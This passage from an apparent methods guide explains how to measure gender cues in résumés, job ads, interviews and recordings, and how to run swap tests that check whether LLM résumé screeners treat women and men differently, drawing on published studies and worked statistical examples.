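Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

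z = δ / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)).

Suppose women's and men's résumés contain 100,000 words each, and "supported" occurs 120 times in the women's and 80 times in the men's. Its overall rate is one in 1,000 words, so an imaginary text of 10,000 words would contain it 10 times. Adding those 10 to each count gives 130 and 90. δ is then 0.37, the standard error is 0.14 and z is 2.7.

Suppose "netball" occurs three times in the women's résumés and never in the men's. The simple ratio is infinite. With the same prior, δ is large, at 3.0, but its standard error is 2.6, so z is only 1.2 and "netball" ranks below "supported". This ranking is statistically sensible, but "netball" may still identify the women who used it.

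Even if women and men write alike, about seven words in 1,000 will have a z-score at least as far from zero as that of "supported" by chance. A tester who compares 5,000 words should therefore expect about 37 such results. The calculation also treats every use of a word as separate evidence, so one applicant who writes "supported" 40 times can distort the result. Counting the applicants who use a word, rather than the number of uses, avoids this. Because the method examines one word at a time, it will also flag "ward" if more women apply for nursing jobs, unless the tester compares applicants for the same job.

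### Sparse regression

A sparse regression considers all the words together and keeps only a few. It is a logistic regression that predicts gender, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The program chooses the coefficients β that minimise

prediction error + λ × Σ|β_j|.

A word gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty it adds. Raising λ leaves fewer words with nonzero coefficients. If "nurse" already accounts for the difference between women's and men's use of "ward", the regression can drop "ward".

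Sparse regression can also hide cues. If "nursery" and "toddlers" nearly always appear together, the regression may keep one and drop the other, and an employer who deletes only the listed word leaves the cue in place. Which word it keeps can change with a slightly different sample, so testers can repeat the regression on many random subsets and record how often it selects each word. A word selected repeatedly, as *Fachkraft* was in the German résumé audit, is a more reliable finding than one selected once. An ordinary sparse regression also gives each word one fixed effect, so it cannot detect when a word's association with gender depends on the words around it.

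### SHAP

A neural network can use such combinations, but it has no single coefficient for each word. *SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's score for one document. It measures how the score changes when the word joins each possible subset S of the other words, then takes a weighted average. For a document with n different words, where v(S) is the score with only the words in S present, the value for word j is

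φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Suppose a leakage classifier gives a résumé a 0.50 probability of being a woman's when "netball" and "captain" are both absent. The probability is 0.80 with only "netball", 0.45 with only "captain" and 0.85 with both. Adding "netball" raises the probability by 0.30 without "captain" and by 0.40 with it, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.35. Adding "captain" lowers the probability by 0.05 without "netball" and raises it by 0.05 with it, so its SHAP value is zero even though it affects the probability both times.

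Thirty different words have more than a billion subsets, so software usually estimates each word's value. The results also depend on what the software substitutes for an absent word. To rank words across a set of applications, testers often average the absolute values. An average can hide a rare cue, such as the name of a women's college, so the highest individual values matter too.

Some researchers use SHAP values to choose which words to delete. These values explain the leakage classifier's predictions, not the screening model's, and they cannot reveal a cue that the classifier missed.

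### Résumés and cover letters

In *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 6.9 million résumés from Chinese recruitment websites from 2014 and 2015. The applicants had stated their own gender. Men wrote longer résumés, while women wrote sentences about 8% longer and used a wider range of words. The researchers' language model associated terms such as "art", "infant" and "education" with women, and terms such as "car", "document" and Arabic numerals with men.

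With equal numbers of women and men, a neural network identified gender correctly 80% of the time from the descriptions of work experience. After the researchers also balanced occupation, education and age, it was still right 72% of the time. Gender was harder to predict for applicants with higher degrees.

Qu and colleagues examined the salaries that 3.5 million applicants hoped for. Applicants whose résumés contained a greater number of different words expected higher salaries, after adjustment for age, education and other factors. The researchers treat this as a premium for language skills, and report that in occupations with more women it is smaller for women but larger for men. Their regression table supports the result for women but not the one for men. The coefficient for the interaction between vocabulary and the share of women is −0.028 for women and −0.006 for men, which would mean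 that the men's premium also shrinks slightly. Longer résumés also tend to contain more different words, so the measure may partly reflect how much experience someone has to describe. The study has no data on the salaries that employers paid, and Qu and colleagues make no causal claim.

In American CVs, the differences look closer to the stereotypes. Yang, Njoto and colleagues, in *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*, studied 1,800 CVs from 16 occupations and found that women used more verbs that suggest low power. A student thesis, *Navigating Gender Bias in Resumes*, found that "assist" and "care" were among the words that best predicted that a CV was a woman's, but it appears to use the same collection of CVs, so it is not independent confirmation.

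Applicants may also change their wording to suit the job. He and Kang (2021), in *Covering in Cover Letters*, asked Canadian undergraduates to revise their own cover letters for one of three jobs, and analyzed 402 of the results. The percentages of feminine words, adjusted for the original letters and other differences, were:

| Job | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | 1.56% | 1.47% |
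| Sales assistant | 1.58% | 1.44% |
| Information technology assistant | 1.31% | 1.45% |

Women used fewer feminine words for the technology job, where they also expected more discrimination. The difference from the administrative job is about one word in a 400-word letter. Men's wording hardly changed, but the difference between women's and men's responses narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The table also shows how pooling jobs can hide a gender cue. Women used more feminine words than men for two of the jobs and fewer for the third, so the averages across all three are almost the same, at 1.48% and 1.45%.

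Toning down feminine language may hurt women, according to He and Kang. Among 1,215 applicants to a Canadian MBA programme, each extra feminine word in a self-description of three to five words was associated with 69% higher odds of an interview for women and 33% lower odds for men. In an experiment, 360 people with hiring experience rated cover letters for hireability on a seven-point scale. Women's letters scored 4.63 with more feminine language and 4.15 with less, while scores for men's letters did not clearly differ. The letters came from real students and differed in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap. The readers were human, so a separate test is needed to find out whether models reward masculine wording.

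### Job advertisements

Gaucher and colleagues found that masculine words made up 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated occupations, such as plumbing and engineering, and 0.70% in those for female-dominated ones, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The difference was smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations, in a second set of 3,640 advertisements for student placements. The share of feminine words did not differ clearly in either set.

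They then wrote masculine and feminine versions of the same advertisements. In one experiment, 63 women rated the appeal of the masculine versions at 4.16 out of 7 and the feminine versions at 4.50. Men tended to prefer the masculine versions, but the difference was less clear. In another experiment, 118 women each read one version of an advertisement for an estate agent. Those who read the masculine version felt less likely to belong, but no less able to do the job. The participants were students who rated the advertisements without applying for jobs. About 7% to 8% of the words in these advertisements were gendered, compared with about 1% in typical real ones.

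Evidence from real job seekers is mixed. *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023) combines an observational study with a field experiment. According to Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023), the data covered 296,000 American postings and 487,000 job seekers, and more feminine wording made only a tiny difference to women's responses.

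He and Kang later studied more than 500 postings for male-dominated jobs at a large Canadian employer. According to UCLA Anderson Review, women made up 41% of applicants when masculine wording was below average and 34% when it was above average. The jobs may have differed, so the researchers also edited a recurring advertisement at an investment firm. According to the title of their article, replacing masculine language increases the gender diversity of applicant pools. Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) discuss the article in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*.

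These results may be compatible, because the American study scored how feminine the wording was, while He and Kang looked at masculine words in male-dominated jobs. For example, removing "dominant" from an engineering advertisement is a different change from adding "compassionate" to it.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, an applicant who writes *soy ingeniera* ("I am an engineer") reveals that she is a woman, and any adjective she applies to herself can reveal it too. Searching for the ending *-a* also finds words that don't indicate the applicant's gender. An *artista* can be a man or a woman, and in *una empresa organizada* ("an organised company") the adjective is feminine because it agrees with *empresa*. A program that looks for these cues therefore has to work out which noun each adjective describes.

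The gendered form of a job title can also affect search results. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compares the rankings that a program produces for the feminine and masculine forms of a title. At each depth d, it calculates the proportion of the first d results that the two lists share, then averages these proportions over all depths. If one form returns jobs A, B and C and the other returns B, A and C, the proportions are 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.67. Identical rankings score 1.

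In *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomly assigned advertisements on a Spanish-language technology job platform to gender-neutral wording. The neutral wording attracted more women, but only when few of the other advertisements applicants considered were also neutral. The benefit may therefore come partly from standing out, and could fade if every employer adopts neutral wording.

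### Predictive words, stereotypes and individuals

A word predicts gender if women and men use it at different rates. A stereotype is a belief about what women and men are like. Arabic numerals were associated with men in the Chinese résumés, though few people would call them masculine. A stereotypically feminine word such as "compassionate" does not predict gender if both groups use it equally often. An auditor who checks only for stereotypes will miss cues like the numerals, and one who checks only for prediction may overlook a stereotyped word that still influences a reader.

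LLMs can add stereotyped words themselves. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 to describe 24 invented job seekers, three times each. It used 27 relational or emotional adjectives for women and 11 for men, and 13 leadership adjectives for women and 25 for men. Repeated descriptions of the same profile are not independent, so the reported significance (p = 0.002) probably overstates the certainty. The prompt stated each person's gender, which may explain why the stereotypes were clearer here than in the German résumés, where the models saw only names.

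Even a clear average difference is a weak basis for guessing one person's gender. Suppose 40% of women and 30% of men write "supported". In a pool with equal numbers of women and men, 57% of the people who use the word are women, so guessing "woman" is wrong 43% of the time. Very large samples also make tiny differences look important. With as many résumés as Qu and colleagues had, a word used by 30.2% of women and 30.0% of men would have a z-score of nearly 6, but on its own it would be almost useless for guessing anyone's gender.

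### Separating job-relevant wording from the rest

Some words that predict gender also describe what a person can do. An employer can separate these from incidental wording by writing down the job's requirements before seeing the flagged words, then reading each word in its sentence. In "assisted in 200 operations", the number and setting describe experience that a hospital needs to know about. "Assisted" may describe the person's role accurately or understate it. If another applicant could truthfully describe the same work with a different verb, the choice of verb should not affect the score.

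If the employer has an independent measure of ability, such as a work-sample test, it can check whether a word that reveals gender also predicts ability among women and among men separately. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute for such a measure because recruiters may have rewarded the wording itself.

The same distinction applies to advertisements. Gaucher and colleagues point out that an employer can ask someone to "analyze markets" or to "understand markets" for much the same task. Other gendered words describe real working conditions. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, studied about 158,000 Indian advertisements and 6.45 million applications. Advertisements with male-gendered words that signalled frequent travel or unusual hours offered higher pay and had a smaller share of female applicants. Deleting "frequent travel"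 would give an advertisement a less masculine score, but the job would still require travel.

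## Measuring gender cues in interview answers, voice and video

An interview contains more gender information than a résumé. Candidates answer open questions in their own words, and a recording also captures their pitch, intonation, face and movements. Interviewers may also ask women different questions, give them less time or use a harsher tone with them than with men. An auditor can apply the leakage test used for résumés to the candidate's answers, voice and video, but needs other methods to assess the interviewer.

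### One leakage test for each channel

Researchers usually divide a recorded interview into three channels. The *verbal* channel is what the candidate says, normally as a transcript. The *paraverbal* channel is how the candidate sounds, including pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the voice. The *visual* channel covers facial expressions and movement.

The tester trains one leakage classifier on each channel and another on all three together. The combined score measures the gender information available to a model that receives the whole recording, and the separate scores show how much each channel carries. If most of it comes from the voice, the employer could score transcripts instead of recordings.

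The test set for every channel should contain the same candidates, so that differences between the scores reflect the channels rather than the people. The tester should also separate the two speakers in each transcript and remove names and titles, because an interviewer who says "Thank you, Ms Okafor" reveals the candidate's gender. Speech recognition is less accurate for some accents, and if it also makes different mistakes with women's and men's voices, those mistakes become gender cues in the transcript.

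### Chat interviews

A chat interview contains only words. In *Mitigating gender bias in structured interview responses*, Jayaratne, Jayatilleke and Dai measured how much gender information leaked from the answers of 633,413 applicants to two large retailers in the UK and Australia, 53% of them women. Each applicant typed answers to five to seven open questions about past behaviour and situations at work. The three researchers work for Sapia, which sells the interview platform.

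The platform turns the answers into 21 scores for personality traits, language fluency, the tendency to change jobs often, and competencies such as drive and accountability. *Gender differences in language*, another extract from the study, explains that the researchers expected these scores to contain less gender information than the answers because each score follows a defined rubric.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict gender from the raw answers and several other classifiers to predict it from the 21 scores. On held-out applicants, the network was right 78.5% of the time and the other classifiers about 60%, regardless of algorithm. Always answering "woman" would have been right 53% of the time, so the scores still contained some gender information. If the models' outputs for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, accuracies of 78.5% and 60% correspond to AUCs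 of about 0.87 and 0.64.

Sapia concludes in its summary that language data can be used to score candidates "without inducing gender biases". The leakage test can't establish this, because twenty-one numbers hold less information of every kind than several paragraphs of text, so some gender information would probably disappear even if the scores were useless.

An accuracy of 60% is also compatible with very unequal outcomes. Suppose an employer ranks equal numbers of women and men on a single bell-shaped score and shortlists the top 10%. If a classifier can guess gender from that score with 60% accuracy, about 14% of one group and 6% of the other would be shortlisted, an impact ratio of 0.40. The real ratio would depend on how an employer weights the 21 scores, since differences between women and men could add up or cancel out.

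Whether the scores are valid is a separate question, which depends on how well they predict job performance and whether they do so equally well for women and men. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns that even a fluent automated interview may reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

### Video interviews

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, compared interview answers, voice and video. They recruited 733 people, mostly students near the end of their degrees, who recorded answers to six questions for an imaginary job as a team leader. At least three trained research assistants rated each person's hireability on a five-point scale.

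The researchers then selected 262 women and 262 men with almost the same average rating. If an employer had chosen the top 10% by these human ratings, the impact ratio would have been 1. But if the raters undervalued women, the women selected this way were better candidates than the men, and the study would not reveal it.

For each channel, the researchers trained one model to predict the hireability ratings and another to predict gender. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They later removed the features that best predicted gender, ten at a time, and kept the version whose gender AUC was closest to 0.5. The results are averages over 100 random divisions of the data. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's ranking and the human ratings, and calculated the impact ratio as if the employer selected the top 10%.

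| Channel | Gender AUC | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Gender AUC after removal | Accuracy after removal | Impact ratio after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Paraverbal | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Visual | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Combined | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Voice predicted gender almost perfectly, as one would expect from pitch. The visual features covered facial movements, face size and upper-body motion but not hair or clothing, so a model given the video itself could probably do much better than 0.79.

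Booth and colleagues calculated the impact ratios by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one, regardless of gender, so chance alone pushes the ratios below 1. An employer who chose 52 of these 524 people at random would get an average ratio of about 0.82. The values of 0.87 are therefore no evidence of a gap, and 0.76 suggests a modest one at most. Only the visual model's 0.52 is clearly low, and the ratio doesn't show which gender was selected less often.

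Channels that leaked more gender information did not consistently have larger gender gaps. The paraverbal channel leaked the most, but its impact ratio was the same as the verbal channel's. The visual channel leaked less than the paraverbal channel but had by far the worst impact ratio. It was also the least accurate, so an employer would lose little by ignoring the video.

Removing gender-predictive features affected the three channels very differently. About two thirds of the verbal features remained, and accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.36. Only eight of the 125 paraverbal features remained, and the model became nearly useless. Almost no visual features remained, so the apparent improvement in the impact ratio from 0.52 to 0.80 probably arose only because the model was ranking people more or less at random. Roughly 3,760 of the about 3,768 features in the reduced combined model were verbal,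 so it was in effect a transcript model.

An employer may lose less than the drop in accuracy suggests, because the models predicted the assistants' impressions, not performance at work. The assistants' ratings correlated only weakly with tests of general mental ability (0.15) and verbal ability (0.22). If the assistants rewarded a gendered way of speaking, a model that ignored it would agree with them less often but might judge candidates better.

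Before removal, the correlation between the combined model's rankings and the human ratings was 0.09 higher for women than for men, and removal reduced this difference to zero. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Muralidhar and colleagues in which predictions were more accurate for men, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the difference always favors the same gender.

The researchers also tried *gender-norming*, which rescales every feature separately for women and men so that both groups have the same average. This lowered the AUC for the voice to 0.69 and for the visual features to 0.58, but raised it for the words from 0.73 to 0.99. The AUC for the words probably rose because most people never use most phrases. Suppose women use a phrase 0.4 times on average and men 0.2 times, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. After rescaling, a woman who never uses it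 gets −0.5 and a man who never uses it gets −0.25, so their gender can be inferred from the value. Booth and colleagues advise against the method, which American law has banned for employment tests since 1991.

The AUCs after removal may understate how much gender information remains. The researchers chose which features to delete using the same 524 people they tested the result on, and a more capable classifier than a random forest might still detect gender from the remaining words. Other methods, such as adversarial training, make a video model discard gender information during training.

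### Speaking style in anonymized transcripts

Interview transcripts still reveal a candidate's style of speaking after names are removed. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs score these styles differently. They recorded practice interviews with 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland and 100 Indian students, replaced names and places with placeholders, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the transcripts from 1 to 5. They lost a few recordings to technical problems, which left 95 transcripts from the UK and Ireland to compare with 99 from the Indian students.

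Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. The British and Irish transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability in a regression that adjusted for vocabulary variety, sentence length, readability, and the use of hedging and assertive words. Longer sentences and more readable language were both associated with lower scores.

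The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The Indian participants were all 18 to 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and may have had better experiences to describe. The regression did not adjust for age or work experience. The speech recognition program may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors were in names, which the researchers had removed.

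The study compares national groups, so it doesn't show whether LLMs score women's style lower than men's. Women made up 64% of the British and Irish group and 42% of the Indian group, but that 22-percentage-point difference can't plausibly explain the 0.44-point gap, because the models would have to rate women two points higher than men to produce a gap that large.

The mechanism carries over to gender. A model can still respond to style after anonymization, so if women and men tend to speak differently, it may score them differently without any explicit cue. Hedging, which people often associate with women, had no clear effect on the scores in this study. To check for style effects, an auditor can compare the scores of women's and men's anonymized transcripts, then add measures of style to the comparison to see which account for any gap. The auditor also needs an independent judgement of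 the answers' content, since a lower score may reflect a weaker answer.

Rao and colleagues also put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts, using names that signalled different genders, regions and castes. Gender had small effects on GPT-4o's ratings of hireability (p = 0.031) and overall impression (p = 0.034), but follow-up comparisons did not confirm them. So an audit that changed only the names would have found little, even if the models were responding to style.

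### Interview answers written by LLMs

Some of the style in a transcript may come from software. In *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, Kong, Ahn and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Claude model to answer five common interview questions for applicants to 60 jobs. Each prompt contained a popular American name and a matching pronoun. Answers for men were longer and contained more language about achievement and risk, while answers for women referred more to other people and emotions. The pattern was similar across the three models and five questions.

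These models are several generations old, and the pronoun made gender more obvious than a name alone would have. *Comparative analysis of gender bias in interview responses* (Memon, 2026) has since compared answers in English and Italian, which, like Spanish, has grammatical gender.

A candidate who memorises such an answer will bring its gender cues into the interview. A tester can use the German résumé audit's method to measure how much an LLM adds to these cues. Candidates can again avoid the problem by leaving their name and pronouns out of the prompt.

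### The interviewer's conduct

If an interviewer interrupts women more often than men, the women's answers will be shorter and may deserve lower scores when judged only on what was said. A scoring model without access to gender will then pass on the disadvantage, so an assessment of process fairness has to cover the interviewer's behavior too.

The best recent evidence comes from *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025), which studied 60,000 sessions on an American website where software engineers practice interviewing each other by video. Women's ratings for code quality were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, but their ratings for communication were no different. In a later period, when the website ran automated tests on the code, the gap in code quality ratings was 11% of a standard deviation, or 8% after adjusting for the test results. Showing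 interviewers those results before they gave their ratings did not narrow the gap.

The researchers then had computer science students rate code from the website without meeting its author. Some students saw the programmer's first name and others saw only initials. Neither group rated women's code lower than men's, although the live interviewers had. The raters were different people, but the result suggests that the gap arises during the conversation. The gap was also larger in longer sessions, by 2.6% of a standard deviation for every additional 15 minutes.

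Amer and colleagues had an LLM analyse practice interviews from a similar website, where candidates' voices were audible but their faces were hidden. According to the LLM, interviewers were more often condescending, harsh and impatient with women, and they explained less and listened less. Women apologised more than men and ended sentences with a rising tone more often. The interviewers' harsher conduct and the women's apologies were both associated with lower ratings.

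This part of the evidence is weaker. An interviewer may become impatient because a candidate is struggling, so the correlation does not show that the impatient tone lowered the rating. The LLM may also have interpreted the same remark differently when the candidate was a woman. To reduce that risk, a tester can give the LLM only the interviewer's words, with gender cues removed, and compare its judgements with those of human readers.

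An employer with recordings or transcripts of its own interviews can compare four things for women and men:

- *Questions*: which of the planned topics the interviewer raised, and how difficult the questions were.
- *Follow-ups*: how many the interviewer asked per answer, and whether they invited more detail or challenged what the candidate had said.
- *Time*: the length of the interview, the candidate's share of the talking and the number of interruptions.
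- *Tone*: ratings of the interviewer's words by people who don't know the candidate's gender.

The comparison should be between women and men who had the same interviewer for the same job. Suppose one interviewer sees 40 women and 10 men for 12 minutes each, and another sees 10 women and 40 men for 20 minutes each. Overall, women get an average of 13.6 minutes and men 18.4, although each interviewer gives women and men the same amount of time. The overall difference still matters because women get less time, but the remedy is to change how the employer assigns candidates to interviewers.

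An auditor needs about 1,100 interviews with women and 1,100 with men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 12% of a standard deviation. Detecting a large difference, such as when an interviewer regularly asks women about childcare, takes fewer interviews.

After removing stated gender, the tester can also run a leakage test on the interviewer's side of the transcript to look for differences that nobody thought to count. A high AUC means interviewers speak differently to women and men. The tester then has to read the passages that most reveal the candidate's gender, because some will be reasonable responses to what the candidate said.

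Fixed questions leave less room for such differences. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT, 2021), a British consultancy, advises employers to write the questions and scoring criteria before the interviews, get feedback on whether the questions are fair, and collect data over time to check for disparities.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer can follow a fixed guide more consistently than a large team of recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested one in a field experiment with a recruitment company in the Philippines that hires customer service staff. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to the AI, which interviewed by telephone, and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

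The AI covered an average of 6.8 of the 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 for the human interviewers. It covered ten or more topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. Job offers went to 9.7% of applicants assigned to the AI and 8.7% of those assigned to a human. In the abstract of a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) describe the AI's interviews as more structured and consistent but still responsive to individual applicants.

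In a survey of applicants, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human (p = 0.02). In Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian describes this as half as much reported discrimination.

The percentages are based on just 62 reports of discrimination in the AI group and 22 in the human group. The paper gives the group sizes as 1,818 and 346, but the percentages fit totals of 1,880 and 368, so the published sizes probably leave out the people who reported discrimination. With the larger totals, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points. Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it.

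The survey also measured how applicants felt, which may differ from how the interviewers treated them, since an applicant can rarely tell whether someone of another gender got easier questions. Jabarian and Henkel pool women and men in their main results and use gender only as a control variable, so these results do not show whether the AI narrowed or widened a gender gap in job offers. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the experiment.

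The AI did not make the process blind either, because recruiters received the audio recording with the transcript and could hear the applicant's voice. Speaking style may also have affected who got an offer. In the human-led interviews, applicants who used a richer vocabulary were more likely to get one, and those who asked more questions or often made short sounds of agreement were less likely to. Applicants asked fewer questions and made fewer of these sounds in the AI-led interviews. If women and men differ in such habits, switching to an AI interviewer could raise or lower women's chances relative to men's.

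An auditor can check whether an AI interviewer's questions, follow-ups and timing differ between women and men, just as with a human interviewer. The topic count from this experiment would not be enough, because it includes a topic only if the interviewer raised it and the applicant gave a substantial reply. A lower count for women could mean that the AI raised fewer topics with them or that they gave shorter answers.

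### Masking voices and faces

Some researchers have tried disguising candidates' gender so that live interviewers can't react to it. Kim, Sandhaus and Fussell (2023), in *VR Job Interview Using a Gender-Swapped Avatar*, interviewed eight students, five men and three women, in virtual reality. Each student appeared as an avatar of their own or the other gender, generated from a photograph. Software disguised every voice, and raised or lowered the pitch for students with a gender-swapped avatar.

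Students with swapped avatars reported less anxiety than those with matched avatars (p = 0.02), but the groups did not clearly differ in reported confidence, competence or ability to perform. Participants also rated recordings of one another, and those ratings did not differ significantly between swapped and matched avatars. With eight people, the study could easily have missed even a large effect. The paper's results table lists four students in each group, but its totals fit groups of three and five.

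Kim and colleagues suggest that a swapped avatar may reduce anxiety by making candidates feel anonymous. But it may be unpopular, since none of the participants wanted to create an avatar that did not look like them. Some also missed facial expressions because they couldn't tell how the interviewer was reacting without them.

An employer should run the paraverbal leakage test on masked recordings before relying on a voice mask, because changing the pitch does not remove intonation or rhythm, including the rising tone that was more common among women in the programming interviews. Even if voice and face were perfectly disguised, the words would remain, and Booth and colleagues could predict gender from words with an AUC of 0.73.

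## Testing whether a screening system acts on gender cues

An auditor can find out whether a screening system acts on the gender cues it receives by running a swap test, which compares the system's decisions on a woman's and a man's version of the same application. Economists developed the method to test human employers by sending fictitious résumés in response to real job advertisements. Testing software is much easier, because an auditor can submit 100,000 applications without taking up any recruiter's time.

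### The swap test step by step

1. Choose real or synthetic applications for the jobs that the system will screen.
2. Make a female and a male version of each by changing the name, title, pronouns and any other stated gender.
3. Check that the system registers the change.
4. Randomise the order in which the system receives the versions.
5. Repeat the test, including with applications that have not changed at all.
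6. Compare the two decisions within each pair, for each type of job separately and then for all jobs together.

Real applications, such as those a school district has received for teaching posts, resemble the ones the system will process in use. But they contain gender cues besides the name. If the auditor changes only the name, "Adam" may appear to have captained the women's chess club, and that contradiction may distort his score. Synthetic applications avoid such contradictions but tend to be more uniform. Both kinds of test need plenty of borderline candidates, since a new name will rarely change the result for someone who is clearly qualified or clearly unqualified.

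The two names should differ only in gender. Replacing Anna with Jamal also changes the applicant's apparent ethnicity, and some names suggest an age or social class. Testing many names for each gender keeps the result from depending on one unusual name. A third version of the application with no stated gender helps show whether the system lowers scores for one gender or raises them for the other.

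Step 3 is easy to forget. *Minimal But Conditional*, a 2026 audit of commercial and open-weight models, points out that studies rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all. If a parser deletes names before the model receives the résumé, swapping names will show no gap, however biased the model is. An auditor can check for this by asking the model, in a separate session, what gender the applicant is. A stronger check is to plant a bias, for instance by instructing the model to deduct five points from women's scores, and confirm that the test detects it.

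Repeating tests matters because an LLM may give different answers to the same question. Testers often reduce this randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, but an employer may use a different setting. Submitting some applications twice without changes shows how often decisions change by chance.

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how often the two decisions in a pair differ. If changing the name alters 5% of decisions, an auditor needs about 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap. With 200 pairs, chance alone could easily produce an apparent gap of three points in either direction.

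Ideally the auditor tests the whole system, with the employer's own prompt, parser and cut-off. Outsiders often can't, because hiring systems are usually proprietary, according to a Brookings article on bias in résumé screening. Most published swap tests therefore use general-purpose LLMs in the role of a recruiter.

### Analysing the pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports one of the largest such tests. It used about 6,000 American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented applicants with identical education, work history and age. The gender test had 48,048 pairs of applicants, eight for each advertisement. Each pair compared a man's name with a woman's, and half the pairs used names common among white Americans while the other half used names common among Black Americans. Each of 13 models was given the role of hiring manager, read one applicant at a time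 and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023, gave the woman and the man the same answer in 45,471 pairs. In 1,750 pairs it accepted only the man, and in 827 only the woman. The pairs with the same answer cancel out, so the gap is

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 923 / 48,048 = 1.92 percentage points in favour of men.

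To check whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the pairs with different answers. If gender had no effect, each of those 2,577 pairs would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like the toss of a coin. With b as the number of pairs that favour the man and c as the number that favour the woman, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 922² / 2,577 ≈ 330.

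A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test treats the pairs as independent, but each advertisement appears in eight of them. Gao and colleagues therefore also ran a bootstrap that resampled whole advertisements rather than pairs, and estimated the gap at between 1.71 and 2.13 points.

How large a 1.92-point gap is depends on the underlying acceptance rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, about 92% of the men and 90% of the women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.98. It rejected about 10% of the women and 8% of the men, so women were roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected. An employer who wanted a short list would need a much stricter screen, and the gap might be different there.

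### Newer models

Of the other 12 models, ten favoured women, usually by less than one point, and two showed no clear gap. Seven of the 13 results are below.

| Model | Release | Share of applicants accepted | Pairs with only the man accepted | Pairs with only the woman accepted | Men's rate minus women's (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 |
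| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 |

The remaining six favoured women by 0.18 to 0.84 points. The smallest of these gaps, for Gemma 4, is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

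Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap. It accepted about 22% of the men and 28% of the women. The impact ratio for men was 0.79, just under the American rule of thumb of 0.8. The four models from 2026 all had gaps of less than 0.7 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, and think changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text may explain it. But the reversal depends on a single model from 2023. They also don't explain why GPT-oss-120b accepted 45% of applicants in the gender test but only 13% in a parallel test of race that used the same prompt and the same kind of profiles. Something other than the names may have changed between the two tests.

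Gemini 2.5 Flash's average gap is practically zero, yet it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,759 pairs, or one in 13. Some of these differences may be random, and some may come from the particular names, with the woman's name doing better in some pairs and the man's in others. In either case, an applicant who loses an interview because of a name has a complaint, even if the losses balance out between women and men.

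The models also had little information about each job, because the prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date of the advertisement but no list of requirements. Gao and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family. The name might have less influence on a model that can compare an applicant's skills with a detailed job description. The results pool all the jobs, which can hide gaps that go in opposite directions in different jobs.

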